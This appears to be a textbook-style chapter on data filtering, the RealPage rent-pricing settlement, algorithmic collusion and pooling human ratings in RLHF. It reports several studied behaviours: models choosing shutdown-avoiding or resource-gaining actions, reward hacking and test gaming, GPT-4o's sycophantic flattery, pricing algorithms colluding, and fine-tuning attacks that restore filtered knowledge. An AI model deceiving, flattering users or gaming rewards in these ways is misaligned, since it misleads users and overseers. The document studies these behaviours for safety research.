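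*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds subliminal learning without LoRA, and between models that differ in starting parameters, pretraining text, size or architecture. Its experiments use base models, which have had no chat training, so the two sets of results may differ partly because the settings do. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. Sharing a base model therefore seems to make transfer more likely, but no longer looks strictly necessary.

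In the perfect-labels experiment, Azarbal and colleagues treated transfer to other base models as evidence against a hidden signal. That evidence is weaker if hidden signals can sometimes cross between models. The traces in which the model openly discusses the tests still support the reasoning explanation.

In both lines of work, training on filtered data changed what a model tended to do, and the model needed no new ability to name wolves or special-case a test. Filtering pretraining data, by contrast, can remove an ability.

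### Filtering out knowledge before training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the clearest success for filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted models whose parameters anyone can download to lack knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied the filter. They then tested the models with questions about biology that is related to such weapons but harmless in itself.

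The strong filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in the final one. A weaker version sent flagged documents in the final stage to a classifier, which kept some of them.

Filtering reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous topics without a noticeable loss of ability elsewhere. Filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each answer separately. On multiple-choice questions, they did better than chance but worse than the unfiltered model. The researchers were careful with these questions because always choosing the longest answer gave 46% accuracy on the original set.

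The knowledge was also hard to restore. Existing safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text.

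Filtering did not stop the models from answering well when the prompt included a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence the researchers tested, alone or combined with filtering, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with a supplied passage.

In the perfect-labels experiment on test gaming, the prompt contained an incorrect test case, and a model needed only ordinary programming skill to exploit it. Filtering out the knowledge needed for that hack would also remove much of the skill that makes a coding model useful.

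O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on *propensities*, such as a tendency to write toxic text or to comply with harmful requests. A precise scientific fact appears in a small share of documents, so removing those documents can keep a model from learning it, but a propensity doesn't depend on precise facts and can arise from many kinds of text. They point to two other projects that filtered toxic or harmful text before training and then trained the models to be safe. These models were sometimes less resistant to attack than models pretrained on unfiltered text. One explanation is that a model needs some knowledge of harmful behaviour to learn to avoid it.

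### Filtering text about AI

Filtering text about AI tests more directly whether filtering can change a model's dispositions. The internet contains many stories and technical discussions of AI systems that deceive people or seek power, and a model that learns to predict this text may behave the same way when someone addresses it as an AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed in how much of this text they received.

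The researchers trained one model on unfiltered text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, which cut 9.3% of the main pretraining documents. They trained each of the other two on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems that behaved badly, and the other's described AI systems that behaved well in high-stakes situations.

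The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served a goal such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources at the expense of what people wanted. They drew some questions from articles and others from textbooks, and wrote the synthetic documents only about scenarios similar to those in the article questions. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any chat training.

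| Pretraining text | Article questions (%) | Textbook questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Unfiltered, with bad examples added | 51 | 40 |
| Unfiltered, with good examples added | 9 | 6 |

Filtering did change a disposition here. Random guessing would give 50%, so the filtered model's lower scores do not look like simple ignorance of AI. But adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing bad ones, and its effect carried over to questions without matching documents. Doing both gave results similar to adding good examples alone.

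These scores come from models of one size and measure a choice between two written actions, which is weaker evidence about a model's aims than its behavior when it can act. In related work on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reported that training a model on documents about reward hacking changed how often the model engaged in it. Most of the change came within the first 64 steps, or about 59 million tokens. The experiment used a large volume of synthetic text, so it does not show how much the scattered discussions of reward hacking in ordinary pretraining data affect a model.

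Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same chat and preference training. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had received good examples chose the bad action in 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model that had received bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one, although it had done worse on these questions before chat training, so a developer who compared the two at that stage would have ranked them wrongly. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

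## Using older or coarser data: the RealPage rent-pricing case

Engineers or regulators can weaken records instead of deleting them. *Ageing* means using only records older than a set limit, and *aggregation* means replacing individual records with averages, totals or votes. In November 2025 the US Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, the largest US supplier of software that recommends rents to apartment landlords. The proposal combined ageing, a form of geographic aggregation and outright restrictions.

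The department and several states had sued RealPage under the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain competition. They alleged that RealPage gathered competing landlords' confidential records, such as signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, and used them to recommend rents to the same landlords. They also alleged that the software's design aligned the landlords' prices. RealPage admitted nothing, and no court tried the claims.

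The first allegation concerns the data, and the second concerns the rule for calculating rents from it. The intended goal comes from competition law, which is meant to ensure that landlords set rents independently. Software that raised landlords' profits by aligning their rents could do what its makers wanted and still defeat that goal.

The court almost certainly gave the RealPage settlement final approval, although reports of the approval conflict. *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (MLex, 2026) has "final" in its headline but "preliminary" in its summary, both dated 18 May. A day later, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported that the judge had signed off on the deal. In a July filing in the same case, the Justice Department (2026) described the RealPage judgment as "entered", which is the final step.

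### What RealPage may still use

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) separates two phases of the software's work. *Model training* analyses past records to build models that predict supply and demand. *Runtime operation* applies those models to a particular building and produces a recommended rent.

At runtime, RealPage may generally use only public information and the landlord's own confidential data. If a building has less than two years of records and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may fill the gap with another owner's records, but only from a different metropolitan area.

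The rules for training are looser. RealPage's main product relies on three models. One predicts whether a prospective tenant will apply for an apartment, and the other two predict whether a current tenant will renew, before and after the landlord has approved a renewal offer. RealPage may train them on competing landlords' confidential data under these conditions:

- The data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from an active lease. Leases in a copy of a database that is at least 16 months old count as inactive.
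- The three existing models may distinguish places no more finely than by state. Future models that use such data may not distinguish places within the country at all.
- Competitors' rents may enter the training of only one model, which predicts renewal after an offer. That model needs the offered rent to predict the tenant's answer.

The department reasons that a 16-month-old copy contains virtually no leases still in force, because the most common lease term is 12 months and only about 7% of leases run longer. It defends the state limit by noting that states tend to be larger than the largest local market in its complaint. That argument is weaker for a state where one city has most of the apartments, because the statewide figure is close to the city's.

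The twelve-month limit is much stricter than the three-month limit in the 1996 US antitrust guidance for health care, which many industries had treated as a guide. That guidance described a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and costs. To qualify, a survey had to be run by a third party and use data more than three months old. Each statistic had to combine at least five providers, none with more than 25% of the weight, so that nobody could identify a provider's figures. The department withdrew the guidance in February 2023. Doha Mekki, then a senior official in its antitrust division, argued that machine learning and pricing algorithms can make old data more valuable to competitors.

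The settlement allows old and coarse data for training, but making data older or coarser does not always make it acceptable to share. Under the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage may not use its pricing software to show one landlord another's confidential data "regardless of form, aggregation, anonymization, or age", apart from some older survey data.

### The same rule with worse estimates

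A small model shows what ageing can change. Two landlords have no costs, and each rents out

a − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price)

apartments. The number a measures the strength of demand. Suppose each landlord chooses the price that maximises its own profit, taking the rival's price as given. Landlord 1's profit is p₁(a − 2p₁ + p₂), which is highest when a − 4p₁ + p₂ = 0. With equal prices, this gives p = a/3.

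Now suppose one rule sets both prices to maximise the landlords' combined profit. Raising p₁ sends tenants to landlord 2, and the combined profit includes the rent they pay there. The condition becomes a − 4p₁ + 2p₂ = 0, which gives p = a/2 when the prices are equal.

The software has to estimate *a* from data. The table shows the price each rule would set using current data, older data from a period of weaker demand, and data averaged over two cities where *a* is 12 and 9.

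| Data | Estimate of a | Price, separate profits | Price, joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| Stale | 10.8 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Average of two cities | 10.5 | 3.5 | 5.25 |

The joint price is 50% higher than the separate price in every row, because ageing and averaging the data change the estimate of a but not the aim. Even the stale joint price of 5.4 is well above 4, the price landlords would reach separately with perfect data. This example is an illustration, not a finding about RealPage's software, and the settlement papers contain no claim that the software maximises landlords' joint profit.

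Stale data lowers prices here only because demand has risen. If demand had fallen from 12 to 10.8 and both rules still used 12, they would charge too much. Averaging also raises prices in the city with weaker demand, where the separate price rises from 3 with local data to 3.5 with the average. A reward model fitted to people's old judgements can likewise be out of date even though what it rewards hasn't changed.

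The result does depend on which quantity the worse data distorts. Suppose demand is a − b × (own price) + d × (rival's price). The two prices are then

separate: a/(2b − d)  joint: a/(2b − 2d)

In the table, b is 2 and d is 1. The joint rule gives a higher price because of d, which measures how readily tenants move between the two landlords. If worse data led to an estimate of 0.5 for d, the joint rule would give a price of 4 instead of 6, and the separate rule would give 3.43. If the estimate were zero, the two rules would give the same price.

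A data limit can weaken a joint pricing rule if it hides how tenants respond to rivals' prices. The ban on using competitors' confidential rents in two of the three models might do this to some extent. But advertised rents and vacancies are public, and RealPage may still use them, so the ban may hide less than it seems to.

Limiting data also directly addresses the first allegation. If the harm is that landlords learn their rivals' current plans through the software, keeping those plans out of the runtime calculation removes that channel, whatever the pricing rule.

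### The objection to common pricing rules

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit group that favours stronger competition enforcement, sent the department an objection in February. It argues that a shared pricing service can restrain competition either by pooling information from competitors or by giving them common pricing rules. Common rules can do harm even without shared data, and the group said the department had not explained how the settlement would prevent that harm.

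RealPage's recommendations could raise rents even if they were based on no data. Suppose RealPage recommends an arbitrary 20% increase to every client in a market. A landlord who expects competitors to receive similar advice can raise rents by 10% without much fear of losing tenants to them. If every landlord does this, rents rise above the competitive level even though all of them rejected the recommended 20%.

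The two-landlord model makes this more plausible. If both landlords raise their prices 10% from the separate price of 4 to 4.4, each one's profit rises from 32 to 33.44. A landlord who then undercut the other could earn at most 33.62, by charging 4.1, a gain of only 0.18. At the full joint price of 6, undercutting would raise profit from 36 to 40.5. After a modest common increase, landlords therefore have little reason to undercut each other, even without an enforcer.

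The group also doubts that the training limits have much effect, because RealPage may combine year-old confidential records with recent local data from public sources, such as government housing statistics or Zillow's monthly rent figures. If the limits do work, relying on old statewide data could reduce a benefit of algorithmic pricing. The group cites evidence that its widespread use is associated with faster price cuts when demand is weak.

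Some of the group's objections concern drafting. "Subject Property" could mean only the building the software is currently pricing, or every client's building. Under the second reading, RealPage could keep using all its clients' current data in its recommendations. The group thinks other definitions favour the first reading, as does the Justice Department's explanation that runtime prices will use only an owner's own data and public data.

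The group is also concerned about confidential information that a landlord obtains about rivals and types into the software. It believes RealPage is allowed to use this information both in training and at runtime. It is wrong about training, because the Justice Department's text forbids any use of such data there, even if the data is old. Its concern about runtime is sounder. RealPage may not pass one owner's entries to another, but the main runtime ban does not cover data that landlords enter themselves.

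Perlman (2026), in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, reported on 1 May that the government had told the court the settlement fully resolved the problem. The Justice Department's *Response to Public Comments* (2026), published in the Federal Register a week later, answers eight comments and reaffirms the department's support for the settlement. The court approved the settlement within weeks.

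That approval does not settle the economic question, because a court can find that such a settlement falls within the reaches of the public interest without finding that its terms are the best available or that rents will fall. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project had already rejected the deal for the institute's main reason. "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing," he said in response to the department's announcement, according to Common Dreams.

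### Changing the pricing rule

The strongest reply to the objection is that several terms of the settlement change how RealPage's software turns its predictions into a price, rather than the data it is trained on. The Justice Department had alleged that the software included features designed to limit rent decreases.

The complaint said the software's range of recommended rents had a "hard floor", which recommendations could not go below, and a "soft ceiling", which they could exceed. Suppose that, based on accurate predictions alone, the software would recommend rents of 3, 4 and 5 in three successive months. With a hard floor at 4, it recommends 4, 4 and 5, and the average rises from 4 to 4.33. More accurate predictions would not remove the increase, because the floor overrides them. The settlement requires that landlords be able to let recommendations fall below the floor by as much as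 they may rise above the ceiling. It also requires limits on daily changes to be the same for increases and decreases, with the landlord choosing the percentage.

Another term stops RealPage from lowering the target number of leases, except to round it to a whole number. In the two-landlord model, each landlord rents out 12 − p apartments when both charge a rent of p, so a target of 8 leases gives a rent of 4 and a target of 7 gives a rent of 5. A lower target therefore raises the rent even when the software has estimated demand perfectly.

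The remaining changes affect how much influence a recommendation has:

- When a type of apartment reaches its target occupancy, the software may use only that building's own information to raise the rent.
- Landlords who let the software accept recommendations automatically must set their own limits.
- RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting a recommendation or make it harder to reject one.

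These terms act on the decision rule, so they address faults that ageing the data cannot. It is less clear whether they address the common rule in the institute's example. A symmetrical limit does not prevent a recommendation that is too high to begin with, and a landlord who is completely free to refuse the recommendation can still use it as a guide. The institute argues that the gap between recommended and final rents measures this influence better than the share of recommendations that landlords accept.

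A later settlement is stricter in both respects. Willow Bridge, one of the landlords in the same lawsuit, manages more than 240,000 apartments and has its own pricing software. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), filed in July, explains that this software may not use other landlords' confidential data, even for training, however old the data is. Willow Bridge also may not pool pricing data from the different owners whose buildings it manages.

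If Willow Bridge uses another company's software, that software must not contain a rent floor based on competitors' rents or an algorithm trained on data from outside Willow Bridge. Willow Bridge also must not agree with a competing manager to use a particular pricing product. This term addresses shared pricing rules more directly than any limit on the age of the data, although two managers could still choose the same product independently.

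### High prices without shared data

Experiments with separate pricing algorithms support part of the institute's argument. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, the method the agents in the 5-by-5 grid used to estimate the future reward of each move. Each program could see the previous round's prices and received a reward equal to its own firm's profit. The programs exchanged no messages, and nobody told them to cooperate.

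They regularly settled on prices above the competitive level. In the main two-firm experiment, average profit was about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In the two-landlord model, where those profits are 32 and 36, the same result would give each landlord 35.4.

The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other responded with a cut of its own, and over several rounds both returned to roughly their earlier prices. Such a response makes undercutting unprofitable in the long run. If both landlords charge 6, one can undercut and gain 4.5 in the first round. If the other then charges 4 in every later round, the first landlord loses 4 a round compared with continued high prices. With δ as the weight on each successive round, undercutting does not pay when

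4.5 < 4 × δ/(1 − δ)

This holds for any δ above about 0.53, and the programs in the main experiment used 0.95.

Landlords who look only at the present round therefore charge the separate price of a/3. Landlords who each maximise their own profit over many rounds can sustain the joint price, even if nobody's code contains a joint objective and nobody uses confidential data. An inspector would find nothing wrong with the training records.

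Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer later found similar results with language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). They had the models set prices, with instructions to seek long-run profit. The models soon reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions changed how high the prices went.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) showed in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that prices can stay high without punishment. One seller commits to an algorithm with a standard guarantee that it will do nearly as well as the best single price in hindsight. A second seller then chooses prices that do well against that algorithm. Prices can end up close to the monopoly level even if the second seller never reacts to the first, so neither threatens the other.

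*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) also provides some evidence from a real market, German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only when both appeared to have adopted the software. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in the stations' pricing, and they could not see the algorithms.

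### Whether these results are collusion

Many economists hold that collusion requires a scheme of reward and punishment that keeps prices high, so Calvano and colleagues tested how their programs responded to a price cut. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined how the Q-learning programs work and saw no immediate reason for alarm. The programs may also learn too slowly to matter in practice. Those in the main experiment needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, which would take more than a thousand years for a landlord who changes rents daily.

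The programs may instead have learned badly. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) found that apparent collusion can come from too little exploration. Programs that stop trying other prices too soon may never discover that a lower one would earn more. The agents in the grid made the same kind of mistake when they walked into a pit because they had never reached the goal.

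Tenants pay too much under either explanation, but the remedy depends on which one is right. Better learning could lower prices if they are high because of poor exploration, but it could make high prices more stable if they result from a successful strategy of punishment.

The legal question is narrower because this part of the Sherman Act forbids agreements, not high prices themselves. When programs learn separately, there may be no agreement for a court to find. The RealPage case was easier to bring in this respect because competing landlords had each signed a contract with the same supplier.

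### Auditing prices instead of inputs

If separate algorithms can reach high prices from acceptable data, a regulator could examine how they set prices rather than what data they use. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit of this kind, based on a seller's *calibrated regret*. For each price the seller charged, the auditor estimates how much more the seller could have earned by charging a different price on those same occasions. In the long run, this regret should be low for a seller that competes and higher for one that keeps its price above the competitive level, because that seller could have earned more by undercutting.

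The two-landlord model shows what the audit would detect. In every row, both landlords charge the same price and true demand has a = 12.

| How the landlords set prices | Price | Profit each | Best profit for one landlord | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, current data | 4 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Separately, stale data | 3.6 | 30.24 | 30.42 | 0.18 |
| Common 10% increase | 4.4 | 33.44 | 33.62 | 0.18 |
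| Jointly, stale data | 5.4 | 35.64 | 37.85 | 2.21 |
| Jointly, current data | 6 | 36 | 40.5 | 4.5 |

Without examining the training records, the audit easily distinguishes joint from separate pricing, even when both use stale data. But the institute's 10% increase produces exactly as much regret as an honest landlord's stale estimate, so small coordinated increases could pass as errors unless the auditor also checks whether the errors keep going in the same direction.

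Sellers can also mislead the auditor about their costs. If a landlord claimed a cost of 3 per apartment, a price of 6 would appear to be its best response to a rival charging 6, and its measured regret would fall to zero. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) suggest accepting only cost claims that are reasonable for the seller's industry. They also show that the audit needs a stricter measure than the guarantee in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' work, because a competitor can manipulate an algorithm that meets only that guarantee into charging high prices.

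The RealPage settlement allows some inspection of more than the data. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the Justice Department may examine the software's code and ask for documents that explain how it sets prices. With those powers, they can tell whether RealPage follows the terms. The American Antitrust Institute asked the department to also track rents in the markets named in the complaint and to reopen the case if rents stay above the competitive level.

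## Combining many human judgements

Language model developers also routinely combine thousands of people's opinions into one score, which they use as the specified objective in training. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* explains that they do this mainly for questions that have no right answer to check against, such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. The behaviour that training rewards therefore depends on both the opinions and the method of combining them.

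### From choices to a score

A rater sees a prompt and two answers, and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and fit a reward model r, which gives each answer a number. The usual method relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Each recorded choice adds a loss of

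log(1 + exp(r(rejected answer) − r(chosen answer)))

and training adjusts the scores to make the total loss as small as possible. If 60% of raters choose A over B, the best-fitting lead for A is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers then train the language model to give answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

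The formula does not include who made each choice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. If that assumption holds, pooling works well because independent errors cancel out.

### Errors that raters share

Suppose one of two answers is right and each rater independently has a 60% chance of choosing it. A majority of 25 raters picks the right answer about 85% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost always does. Now suppose the wrong answer sounds more confident, so each rater has a 60% chance of preferring it. A majority of 25 then picks the right answer about 15% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 does so less than once in a billion trials.

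The Bradley–Terry fit behaves the same way. The wrong answer's lead settles at 0.41, and adding raters only makes that estimate more precise. With 25 raters, the typical sampling error is also about 0.41, so the right answer sometimes comes out ahead by chance. With 1,001 raters, the error is about 0.06, so the right answer almost never comes out ahead.

Overall accuracy can hide this problem. In the next example, 90% of questions are ordinary ones that each rater gets right 80% of the time. The other 10% are misleading, and each rater gets them right 40% of the time.

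| Raters per question | Right on ordinary questions (%) | Right on misleading questions (%) | Right overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 76 |
| 25 | almost 100 | 15 | 91.5 |
| 1,001 | 100 | 0 | 90 |

Voting greatly improves the labels by the usual measure, but all the errors that remain with 1,001 raters favour the misleading answer. A model trained on those labels can earn a high reward by sounding confident on questions that people find hard to check.

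### The GPT-4o update

Many people like to be agreed with, and a model that learns this may become *sycophantic* and tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

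OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings were real reactions from the people the model was meant to serve. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the user ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

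An invented example shows how accurate ratings could have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

honest: 0.8 − 0.2w  flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer wins when w is above 0.4. The ratings are the same whether w is above or below 0.4, so an engineer who checked them for errors would find none.

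OpenAI's tests before the release had a similar weakness. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it, and the standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. Since the user tests measured approval, they could not show that approval was a flawed measure, just as training reward could not reveal wrong labels in the coding tasks.

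The episode doesn't prove that the ratings caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update combined several changes, including one to how the model used its memory of past conversations. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first explanation, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user who rates an answer immediately may not yet know whether the advice was good.

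### Sincere preferences that conflict

Pooling judgements can also produce a surprising result even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. The raters compare every pair equally often and always choose the answer they prefer.

| Comparison | People who prefer the first answer (%) | Prediction of the fitted scores (%) |
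|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55 | 37 |
| A or C | 55 | 73 |
| B or C | 100 | 82 |

Most people prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C, but the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first, with a score of 0.53 against 0 for A and −0.99 for C. The fit predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, when only 45% do. More data would not change this, because no set of three scores can reproduce the preference percentages for all three pairs. The fit reproduces each answer's average win rate, which is 55% for A, 72.5% for B and 22.5% for C.

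Ranking by average win rate gives the same order as the *Borda count*, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Each person gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last. The average points are

A: 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 0 = 1.10
B: 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.45
C: 0.55 × 0 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.45

One argument for B is that nobody ranks it last, while 45% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers, and critics object that this rewards blandness. Someone who believes in majority rule would choose A, and nobody can tell from the labels which choice is right.

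The result also depends on which answers raters compare. Without C, A would have won, even though C is nobody's first choice. When developers draw both answers in each comparison at random, A comes first only if C accounts for less than 10% of the draws. A language model that often produces rewordings of C could raise C's share above that threshold. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but developers must still decide how to measure similarity.

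Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the scores, because they regard the minority's votes as noise. In this example, that puts A first because A wins both of its contests. This cleaning step replaces the Borda count with another voting rule, the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win.

### Hidden context

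Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is, which criterion they apply, or what day it is. They prove that, whatever the hidden context, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count if it has unlimited comparisons of every pair and a separate score for each answer. Real reward models don't have a separate score for each answer, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases where this makes a model rank two answers in the opposite order to every rater.

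Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Raters say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Most raters have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often.

Suppose 80% of students have high incomes and each loses 1 unit of value from reading about the grant, while each of the other 20% gains 20. The average effect is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, so mentioning the grant is better on average. If the others gained only 2, the average would be −0.4. Raters would split 80 to 20 in both cases, so their comparisons cannot distinguish the two. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone. The Bradley–Terry fit recovers it when hidden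 context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer's value, but that condition fails when one answer matters a great deal to a few people.

In one real dataset, raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. Researchers tested reward models trained on this data with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of these prompts. The figure was 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness data and 25.1% for one trained on both. Raters could have applied each criterion perfectly and still produced this conflict, because the combined training data didn't show which criterion each label was based on.

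Their remedy is to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer and judge the answer by the low end. One version reduced the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. But the method penalises answers whose value varies with hidden context, so it could also penalise information about the grant.

Borda counting also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 55% who prefer A falsely ranked B last, the average points would be 1.10 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.90 for B, and A would win. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. The main example is picking one person at random and following that person's preferences. Raters gain nothing by lying under this rule, but it can leave everyone else with an answer they dislike.

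### The loss in average welfare

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much pooling judgements can reduce average welfare. Each person's value for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry formula applied to their own values, with the difference in value multiplied by a number β. The larger β is, the more consistently people choose the answer they value more. A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations.

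Some loss is unavoidable. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers. For β = 5 this is about 2.5. Gölz and colleagues prove it with a population like the following one. One answer, S, is worth 1 to 20% of people and nothing to the rest. Every other answer is worth 0.1 to the remaining 80% and nothing to the first group. When β is 5, the first group chooses S over another answer 99.3% of the time and the second group does so 37.8% of the time. Overall, S wins almost exactly half of its comparisons.

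All the comparisons therefore look like coin tosses, and no method can tell S from the other answers, even with a million more choices of this kind. But the average value of S is 0.20, two and a half times the 0.08 of any other answer.

RLHF can do worse than this minimum. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, its distortion is at most the square of the formula above, or about 6.4 for β = 5. If the model has to stay close to the starting model, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen if most comparisons involve an answer the starting model almost never gives. The fit then depends mostly on those comparisons and may be inaccurate for the answers the model does give.

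*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, narrows this criticism. They study a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards, and trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the starting model gives. When the two match, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. Developers can therefore avoid the worst losses by asking raters to compare answers drawn from the starting model, but some loss is unavoidable even with this better data.

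Gölz and colleagues also show that a different way of combining the same choices, *Nash learning from human feedback*, achieves the minimum distortion. It searches, without scoring answers, for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any other policy. With the three answers above, that policy would always give A.

That guarantee concerns the worst case, so B can still be the better choice in some populations. If the 55% valued A at 1 and B at 0.9, and the 45% valued B at 1 and A at 0, the average would be 0.55 for A and 0.945 for B. A high average can also hide a poor result for a minority, which is why *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) looks for guarantees that hold for particular groups.

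### Separate models for different groups

Developers can fit a separate reward model to each group of raters instead of fitting one model to everybody. They may group raters by demographics or by patterns in their choices. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits several reward models whose combined choices match the observed split among raters, without assigning anyone to a group. A system could then offer several answers or choose the model that best matches the user.

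This solves the grant problem, because only the students who need the information have to see it. It doesn't help when one answer has to serve everybody, because developers must then decide how much weight to give each group. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer gives everyone a value of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, so a developer who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer either answer, while one who cares about equality would pick the first.

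If each anonymous rater makes only one comparison, developers cannot tell which answer satisfies raters more equally. With two comparisons from each rater and some assumptions about the structure of preferences, developers can learn how those preferences are distributed and then optimise whichever measure of welfare they choose.

Training a separate model for each group does not correct a bias that every group shares. If all groups enjoy flattery, each group's model will flatter them in the way they like best. Halpern and colleagues warn that tailoring a model to each person can also reinforce their existing views.

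### Recording how strongly people care

The coin-toss example lacked a measure of how strongly raters preferred one answer to the other. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) propose to measure this by how long raters take to choose. In their model, which is standard in psychology, evidence for the two answers builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a boundary, b, on one side or the other. The evidence drifts at a speed v, equal to the difference in value between the answers, so raters with stronger preferences tend to decide sooner. Without the response times, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula.

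The average time to decide is (b/v) × tanh(bv), where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. Setting b to 2.5 reproduces the choices in the coin-toss example. The 20% who value S at 1 would then take 2.5 units of time on average, and the 80% who value the other answers at 0.1 would take 6.1. The difference between the groups is visible in their response times but not in their choices alone.

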